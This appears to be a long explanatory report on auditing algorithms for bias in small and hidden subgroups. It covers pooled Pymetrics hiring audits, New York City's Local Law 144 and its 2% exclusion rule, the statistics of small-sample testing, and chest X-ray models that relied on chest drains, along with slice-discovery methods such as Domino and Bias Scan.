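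Pooling can even conceal a bias that every job shares. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for a more selective job. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If nine in ten Black applicants apply for the less selective job and White applicants divide evenly between the two, the pooled rates are 60% for White applicants and 57% for Black applicants, and the ratio is again 0.95.

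Bana said that opposite biases were "roughly the pattern we found". The published figures suggest that dilution mattered at least as much. Only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants after correction, so few strong biases in the other direction could cancel the 82 against Black applicants. Smaller gaps in Black applicants' favour may have cancelled some of the bias.

### Whether to pool, and what the company says

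The main argument for pooling is that it reduces noise. With 30 applicants in a group, a few people who play unusually well can change the impact ratio greatly, so an unbiased model will sometimes appear biased. Pooled data can also reveal a slight bias shared by all of a company's models but too small to detect at any single position.

The argument against pooling results is that people apply for particular jobs. American guidelines therefore assess each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that audits of hiring tools should do the same. The official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge results from different jobs and employers. An employer that relies on a pooled report may therefore know little about how the tool affects applicants for its own jobs. Bana told Dunham that the employer bears the legal risk, rather than the company that built the tool.

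Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. For computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only field in which the average fell below 0.8. An auditor could publish the pooled figure alongside the number of positions below 0.8 and the number with too few applicants to judge. That would keep the advantage of the larger sample without hiding the worst positions.

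Pymetrics had reason to think its tools were fair. Bana told HR Dive that the company had published pooled audits showing no measurable bias, and that the new result was a surprise. The company's researchers had reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 between Black and White candidates across 52 models in use in 2019 and 2020, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten had a ratio below 0.8. That spread should have prompted a closer look at individual models.

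Marketplace could not reach Pymetrics for comment on the study. The company now belongs to Harver, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026). Pymetrics deserves some credit for the discovery because it gave the researchers its data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring such access.

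### What the missing records leave unknown

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players answered its questions about race and sex, but each employer decided whether the company could ask. Much of the missing data therefore probably comes from employers that refused, and it may be impossible to test their positions for racial bias. The researchers also lacked applicants' names, so they could not estimate race from surnames as some lenders do.

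Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, this left 772 of the 1,746 positions. The 82 positions are 10.6% of those tested and 4.7% of the full list, which includes 974 untested positions. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm, and they very likely did undercount the number of people affected. The share of positions affected is harder to predict, because employers that refuse to collect data on race may have models that are more or less biased than the rest.

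Comparing each group with the most selected group may instead inflate the count. When several groups apply, the highest selection rate is often partly due to chance, which makes every other group's ratio look worse. The significance test was designed for two groups chosen in advance and does not fully correct for this. Chance of this kind is unlikely to explain gaps averaging 29 points, but it could have pushed some borderline positions past the threshold.

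The study also applies an American standard to applicants from around the world. London was the most common city in the data, and American racial categories may not fit people elsewhere well. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not say whether a fairer model would have picked equally good employees. They also did not know how each employer used the recommendations, and some employers divided applicants into three or five tiers instead of two.

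Even testing every position would not show whether the same people were rejected repeatedly, because each application would be treated separately. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone whose style of play suited few of its models could be rejected again and again. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%.

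### A gap at one stage of hiring can be missing from the final result

An audit that covers only hiring decisions can miss unequal treatment earlier in the process. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. The audit divided the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns matching profiles. The analyst then makes a shortlist, and the employer chooses whom to hire.

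Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. Shortlisting was less equal.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
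| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Age made a difference too. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. The data included no candidates over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall hiring would have passed the system. The hiring figures support this, but pooling was only part of the reason. A pooled audit of shortlists could still have found a gap, because women's overall shortlisting rate was 6.5 percentage points lower than men's in 2017 and 1.3 points lower in 2022. The equal hiring figures are also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically record what employers decide after receiving a shortlist.

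The gaps do not prove discrimination, because the data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records did not give a gender. TalentClue would not reveal how it ranks people. It lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of when they do so, so the audit could not separate the software's effect from the analysts' choices.

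## New York City's audit law and the groups too small to count

Testing each job separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, leaves fewer applicants in each comparison, and eventually some groups are too small to judge. New York City, the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, lets auditors leave the smallest groups out of the comparison.

### What the law requires

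New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that screens job candidates or employees up for promotion. Since July 2023, employers have been barred from using such a tool unless it has had an independent audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

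The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own cut-offs, and a tool that looks fair at the median may be biased at those cut-offs.

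The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The required categories come from a federal reporting form that covers sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, age or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only those categories, so an audit could show no disparity even if the tool rejected most applicants over 50.

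### The 2% rule

Under the city's rules, an auditor "may exclude a category that represents less than 2% of the data" from the impact ratios. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. The department added the exclusion after a second round of public comments. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes it as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

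New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) does not change the exclusion and only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the rules the department had proposed by November 2026 concern hidden fees and AI chatbots.

Gerchick and colleagues found that the exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. In the department's worked example, an invented audit of 2,571 people, three of the 14 combinations of sex and race each make up less than 2% of the total, which shows why an auditor might want to use the exclusion.

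| Group | Applicants | Share of the data | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (most selected) | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 0.90 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 0.88 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 0.79 |

A ratio below 0.8 is the usual warning sign, and the only one in the example belongs to a group that the auditor could leave out. But if the tool had selected one more of those 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90. A ratio that changes this much with one selection is a poor basis for either accusing an employer of bias or clearing it.

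A tiny group can also distort everyone else's results. In a second example from the department, 168 people apply, and three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median. Their 75% rate ties for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the group's 100% rate would have become the benchmark, and the ratio for almost every other group would have fallen by a quarter.

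The 2% rule does not prevent this, because four people are 2.4% of 168. The precision of a group's selection rate depends mainly on how many people are in the group and hardly at all on their share of the data. In an audit of a million applications, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though its selection rate would be accurate to within a percentage point. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share.

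The differences in the second example could easily be due to chance, even though ten of its 14 combinations have impact ratios below 0.8, which makes the tool look badly biased. If the tool treated all 14 groups alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time. The rules don't require any calculation that would show this. They use the phrase "statistically significant bias audit" but don't define it.

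An auditor could instead publish every figure with its uncertainty. Cao, Pham and Pham (2026), in *When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment*, did something similar for software that outlines the heart in ultrasound scans. Only five of their 50 test patients had poor-quality scans. The researchers reported the result for those five but warned that it was unreliable, and they declined to rank the subgroups.

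### How many people a test needs

Finding no errors in a small group is weak evidence that a system works well for that group. If the system is wrong about a share p of a group, the chance that it makes no errors among n members is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use the "rule of three", which treats 3/n as the highest error rate that still fits an error-free result reasonably well. The police facial recognition test included 60 Black women, and a perfect result for a group that size is consistent with a true error rate as high as 5%. For a group of 17, the figure is almost 18%.

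Comparing two groups takes far more people. The number depends on the statistical power the tester wants, which is the chance that a test of a given size detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 sets the significance level, and 0.84 sets the power. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives about 430 people in each group, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many people.

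If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample needs about 21,750 records to include 435 of its members. The tester needs fewer members if they compare the small group with everyone else, because the error rate for everyone else is then known almost exactly. If the small group has the 10% error rate, about 190 members are enough. That still requires about 9,500 records, roughly four times the number of applicants the average Pymetrics position attracted.

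A tool with the same bias can pass or fail depending on the size of the audit. For example, a tool that selects 45% of a small group and 58% of a large one has an impact ratio of 0.78.

| Small group | Large group | Impact ratio | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 0.78 | 1.4 | No |
| 300 | 3,000 | 0.78 | 4.3 | Yes |

With 30 applicants in one group and 300 in the other, a real gap of this size would be statistically significant only a little more than a quarter of the time. An employer that reports "no significant difference" after such an audit may have a fair tool, or may have had too few applicants from the smaller group to detect a gap.

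### How combining traits multiplies the groups

Auditors cannot avoid small groups by checking one trait at a time. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a population with two races, blue and green, each with equal numbers of men and women. A classifier accepts every blue man and every green woman and rejects everyone else.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
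|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier rejects every blue woman and every green man, yet separate audits by race and by sex find equal rejection rates. New York's rules would catch this case because they require audits to check combinations of race and sex, but they would miss the same pattern in race and age.

Each added trait multiplies the number of groups. If New York added disability (yes or no) and three age bands, its 14 combinations would become 84. An audit the size of the department's first example would then average about 31 people per group, with far fewer in many groups. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that this growth leaves most groups with very little data even when the whole dataset is large.

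Kearns and colleagues avoid listing every combination of traits by turning the audit into a prediction task. A second algorithm searches for the group whose results differ most from the average. They proved that no method can do this quickly in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often work well enough in practice. Their measure multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the search, but it also means that a large gap for a small group hardly counts, as in an overall error rate.

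### Why searching many groups produces false alarms

An auditor who tests enough groups will find a significant difference somewhere by chance. At the usual 5% level, 1,000 tests of a fair system produce about 50 significant results, and 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of producing at least one.

The group with the worst measured results in a long list is also likely to be small. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% for each of 100 groups, and the auditor has 20 people from each. The chance that at least one group shows an error rate of 30% or more is about two in three. A developer who then changed the system to help that group would be responding to random variation.

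Stricter tests reduce false alarms but make real bias harder to find. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each group would need roughly 1,300 people instead of 435 to keep the same power. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction used in the Pymetrics study is less strict, but it also raises the standard of proof.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the same problem during training. As groups get smaller, the uncertainty in each estimated gap exceeds the gap itself, and a model trained to remove every apparent gap fits noise. The paper's method, SAFER, corrects only gaps that are large enough to establish statistically. In tests on several datasets, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods where such gaps existed, and left the model almost unchanged where they did not. However, SAFER can leave a real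 gap in a small group uncorrected because the gap cannot be established statistically.

### Testing more people from small groups

The most reliable remedy is to collect more data on the people in question. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample needs about 21,750 people to include 435 of its members. Testers who deliberately recruit 435 members and 435 other people need only 870. They must then weight the results by each group's real share of the population before calculating an overall error rate, because the sample no longer resembles the population. The police facial recognition test did something similar by including far more Black women than a random sample would have.

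This is harder for hiring tools. The city's rules require historical data from real applicants, and allow test data only when there is too little of it for a statistically significant audit. Volunteers can play a game or upload a CV, but they may differ from the people who would apply for the job. Some auditors have also used test data in ways that reveal nothing about bias. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports relied on test data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

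Employers can also combine their historical data, which enlarges every group but mixes different jobs and cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the same vendor, HireVue, seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The researchers could not tell which job the tool was for in 62% of audits.

### Estimates that borrow from other groups

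A statistician can also use what is known about other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. The simplest version takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the overall rate

The weight w is V ÷ (V + s²), where V is the variance of the true rates between groups and s is the standard error of this group's own rate. When a group is small, s is large, so w is small and the estimate stays close to the overall rate.

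Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, groups' true rates typically differ from it by 4 percentage points, and a system makes six errors among 20 members of one group. The group's observed rate is 30%, but its weight, w, is only 0.26, so the estimate of the true rate is about 15%. If the system had made 150 errors among 500 members, the observed rate would be the same, but w would be 0.90 and the estimate 28%.

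Across many groups, estimates of this kind are usually more accurate, because most extreme rates in small groups are partly luck. But they can be badly wrong for a particular group. If the true error rate for the group of 20 is 30%, the estimate is only half what it should be. This kind of mistake is most likely to harm people whom the system treats unlike anyone else, and the main purpose of subgroup analysis is to find them.

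Other versions borrow in more elaborate ways. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fit a second model that describes how the first model's scores vary with people's characteristics and outcomes, then use the second model to calculate each subgroup's performance. They tested this on partly artificial data with known right answers, and on predictions of which patients would return to hospital. For small groups, the method gave more accurate and less erratic results than calculating each group's performance separately.

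*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) starts with the separate result for each group. It then fits a regression that explains those results by race, sex, age and other traits, and adds effects for particular combinations of traits only where the data support them. This method too was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups. It includes a test of whether a regression without the combination effects fits the data.

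That check matters because combining the separate effects of sex and ethnicity can give a wrong estimate. In the police test, the estimate for Black men was nearly eight times too high. The test included enough Black men to reveal the mistake. With only five or ten, the check would probably have missed it, and the report would have contained the wrong figure.

Another approach, in effect, adds imaginary records to each group before calculating its error rate. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that used a Dirichlet prior to steady small-group estimates in this way. If an auditor adds one correct result and one error to every group, a group of four people with no errors gets an estimated error rate of 17% instead of zero, while a group of 400 with no errors gets 0.2%.

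Analysts often estimate the uncertainty in an error rate with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing records and measures how much the result varies. If a group of ten has no errors, every new sample will also have none, and the error rate will appear to be exactly zero. The rule of three allows for a rate of up to 30% in the same group. For this reason, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a standard test for large groups and a method that includes a prior for small ones.

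### Applicants of unknown race or sex

An auditor can count only the applicants whose race and sex are known. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for most. The auditor must report how many people are left out but does not have to work out how including them could change the results.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range by assuming that every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to the same group, and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. The city's first example leaves 250 applicants out of the calculations. If all of them were Native American women, that group would grow from 17 to 267, and its selection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 96%. This assumption is extreme, but even if only ten of the 250 belonged to that group, the impact ratio could be between about 0.5 and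 1.2.

Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. They recommend that auditors publish such ranges and report the selection rate for people who did not state their race or sex.

European law makes this information harder to collect. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from using data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act added an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. These developers may use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They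 must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 grew out of a European Commission proposal to extend this exception to systems outside the high-risk category, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The exception could allow European auditors to check for bias by disability or religion, which New York's law does not require. But it permits the use of data without obliging anyone to provide it, and it does not add applicants to a group that has only 17.

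Some people are missing from the data. Tucker's *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* describes systems that have too little information about someone to produce any result. This can happen to new immigrants, people without internet access, and survivors of domestic violence who use another name. Error rates and impact ratios usually leave such people out, because there is no prediction to evaluate. Tucker proposes that American and European law treat this as a separate harm, and that developers check which people lack the data a system needs. A hiring audit could start by reporting how many applicants the tool failed to score.

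### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the job advertisements and websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one.

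Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish, since the report could help someone sue them, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture. In the 13 distinct reports found for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, and a fifth of all ratios lacked information, mostly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of 116 audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because one audit can contain 23 ratios, but counting audits gives a much less favourable impression than counting ratios.

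In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

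Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the line told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The 32 companies in the review came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review did not cover employers that should have published one but didn't.

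The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to check audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to find out why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows such a process, although *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking the power to set one up.

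*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes different approaches in other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on any legally protected group, but it does not require an audit. Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants from October 2027, and will let courts consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. The Illinois law can apply to bias by age or disability, but to prove it, an applicant will need data that the employer may never have collected.

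Enforcement in New York may become stricter. WilmerHale reports that the department has a larger budget and a new data analysis division. It also reports that the commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

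## Chest X-ray models failed patients whom no label set apart

Collecting more data on a small group helps only if testers know that the group exists. Sometimes the patients on whom a model performs worst share a trait that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification. Their main example is a model that detects a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, on chest X-rays. It did well on patients who already had a chest drain, a tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition, but much worse on patients without one, who still needed a diagnosis.

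### How the drain became a shortcut

The model learned from 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, a public collection that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped to release. A program had searched radiologists' reports for 14 conditions and labelled each image with the ones it found. Pneumothorax was one of the 14, but no label recorded whether an image showed a drain.

A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then sorted the test set's images of collapsed lungs into those with a drain and those without, so that the team could measure the model's performance on each group. They used the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

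The model's overall AUC was 0.87, similar to earlier published results for this kind of model. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Precision, the share of the model's alarms that were correct, was 90% for patients with a drain and 60% for those without.

A model can reduce its training errors by responding to signs of treatment as well as signs of disease. Among the test images labelled as pneumothorax, 80% showed a drain. A drain is easy to see, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be faint. A model that responded only to drains would find 80 of every 100 collapsed lungs and miss the 20 that no one had drained. Because the test images came from the same collection as the training images, the shortcut worked on them too. If a hospital used such a model on new arrivals, it would do worst on untreated patients, who could die if it missed their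 collapsed lungs.

These figures alone do not prove that the model relied on the drain, because doctors often leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to separating the two explanations by comparing small collapses with and without a drain. The models had already learned general features from large collections of images. When the researchers trained only a simple final layer on top of those features, most models did well when a drain was present, but none did better than guessing when it was absent. All of them improved considerably when the researchers retrained the whole model.

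### When an unlabelled group is likely to fail

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four conditions that make a model do badly on a hidden group: the group is rare, its labels are poor, its visual signs are subtle, or a misleading cue, such as the chest drain, goes with the label.

A model for detecting hip fractures did worse on rare and subtle ones. Its AUC was 0.994, and it found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test. But it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. It missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. Only about four of the 38 were missed, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

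The evidence on poor labels comes from a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist who checked them found that the original labels had marked just 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Metal hardware was much less common than joint disease, but the model had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing it, so a model can do well on a rare group if the group is easy to recognise.

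### Why results by race, sex or age miss the group

Suppose a model finds 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 50% in patients without one. If 80% of the men and 80% of the women with a collapsed lung have a drain, the model finds 86% of cases in both sexes, and a comparison by sex shows no gap. If only 70% of the women have a drain, the model finds 81.5% of their cases. A tester would then see a 4.5-point gap between the sexes, but not the 45-point gap that causes it. Dividing patients by race and age as well as sex would not help, because each group would still mix patients with and without drains.

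Any analysis that relies on recorded traits has this limit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a method for finding hidden groups when such records are missing, notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have.

### Relabelling images and reviewing errors

One remedy is for experts to decide in advance which kinds of case matter and label them in the test set. Professional bodies could agree on a standard list. But the list would include only the groups that experts think of, labelling them all may take too long, and a new treatment can make the list outdated.

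Reviewing the model's errors, as in the chest-drain case, does not require a list of groups. The reviewer needs to label only the groups that look suspicious. However, the reviewer has to recognise the pattern, and may easily overlook a rare group that contributes only a few mistakes.

Even a well-known hidden group can stay unlabelled for years. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses drain labels that non-experts added by hand to 3,709 NIH images showing pneumothorax. Researchers have trained drain detectors on these labels to label the rest. One detector, from *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), was 97.1% accurate and found every drain in its test images. CheXpert, another large collection, still has no drain labels of its own. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), researchers built a detector for CheXpert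 that had an AUC of 0.84 on only 60 test images, and kept only the X-rays that it scored very high or very low.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping images automatically. They used k-means clustering to sort the images into a chosen number of groups, based on how similar the model's internal descriptions of them were. In the pneumothorax test, only 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. But the method did not usefully separate the hidden groups in the bone X-rays.

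*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason such clustering can fail. Training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the X-ray. If one of those differences causes the errors, the network's internal description may no longer contain it.

### How Domino finds and names a group

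*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this problem by using a separate model to describe the images. The method needs only labelled examples and the predictions of the model under test.

First, a separate model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. This model was trained on images paired with text, such as X-rays and their reports, so an image's embedding also lies close to the embeddings of phrases that describe it.

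The second step sorts the images into groups, or "slices". Domino assumes that each group has a typical position among the embeddings, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. It then looks for the groups that make the data most probable, where the probability of each image is:

Σⱼ P(group j) × P(embedding | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

The program starts with rough groups, then alternates between assigning images to them and recalculating what is typical of each, until the fit stops improving. The number γ controls how much the model's errors affect the grouping. With γ at zero, the program would group similar images whether or not the model was right about them. With a very high γ, each group would contain one type of error, but its images might have nothing else in common. A useful result would be a group of similar images that are all labeled "collapsed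 lung" but that the model predicted were "healthy".

In the third step, Domino names the group. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves what makes the group unusual. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to that difference.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew which group a model handled badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The researchers made each group rare, tied it to a misleading cue or gave it faulty labels. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. In the tests on photographs, Domino's first choice of name for the group was right in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model failed on it.

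With a success rate of 36%, Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known groups. This figure may understate its performance, because a trained model can have other real weaknesses, and Domino got no credit for finding those. But on photographs with a misleading cue, the kind of problem the chest drain represents, a much simpler method that sorted images into true and false positives and negatives did better than Domino's grouping step. This is probably because a model that relies on a cue makes most of its errors where the cue is misleading, so the errors nearly make up the group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that the tool could give people "a false sense of security", and recommend using it alongside ordinary tests on well-labelled data.

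### Searching combinations of recorded traits

When the data include traits such as age, sex and previous convictions, a program can search combinations of them directly. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) describes Bias Scan, a method that looks for the group whose outcomes differ most from a model's predictions. Four traits with five possible values each produce more than 900,000 possible groups, because a group can include any selection of values for each trait.

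Bias Scan gives each group this score, using the value of q that makes it largest:

score = ln(q) × Σy − Σ ln(1 − p + qp)

Here p is the risk the model predicted for a person, y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if not, and q is the factor by which the group's odds differ from the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of reoffending for each of 100 people, and 20 reoffend. The best q is 0.375 and the score is 9.2. For ten people with the same rates, the score is only 0.9.

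The program takes one trait at a time and ranks its values by how far outcomes depart from predictions, so it doesn't have to check all 900,000 groups. Zhang and Neill proved that working through this ranking can find the best selection of values, which leaves only a few selections to check instead of 31. The program keeps the best one, moves to the next trait, and repeats until the score stops rising. This can end at a group that is not the best overall, so the later version in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) restarts the search from random groups.

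To guard against chance findings, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes assuming every prediction is right, run the same search on the simulated data, and record the highest score. They repeat this many times to learn what scores chance alone can produce, and accept a result from the real data only if its score is higher than about 95% of the simulated ones. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) instead sets a budget for false alarms. Each test uses up part of the budget, and each significant finding adds some back.

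Zhang and Neill tried Bias Scan on 6,172 defendants whom the American risk tool COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10. Defendants with more than five previous offences had a predicted reoffending rate of 60% and an actual rate of 72%. For those with no previous offences, the predicted rate was 38% and the actual rate was 29%. After the researchers corrected for this, the scan found two more groups. Men under 25 had a predicted rate of 50% and an actual rate of 60%. Women charged with minor offences whose COMPAS score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 had a predicted rate of 38% and an actual rate of 21%.

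That odd list of scores has no obvious explanation, so the search may have fitted some noise as well as a real pattern. The scan found no significant bias by race, whereas the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk. Both findings can be true, because ProPublica compared mistaken ratings, while Bias Scan compares predicted and actual rates.

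### Whether people can use the results

Someone has to work out what the examples in an automatically discovered group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs that had been given to a model that detects everyday objects. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

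| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Sets that seemed to make sense often misled the students. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the sets from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the failures within a group. A set might contain 20 snowy scenes in which the model missed a train, even though it detects trains in most snowy scenes.

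Three students described each set of images from the two methods. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets, and all three disagreed for 30%. The study was small, and radiologists might do better or worse with X-rays, but the results are a good reason to check every suspected group on new examples before changing a model.

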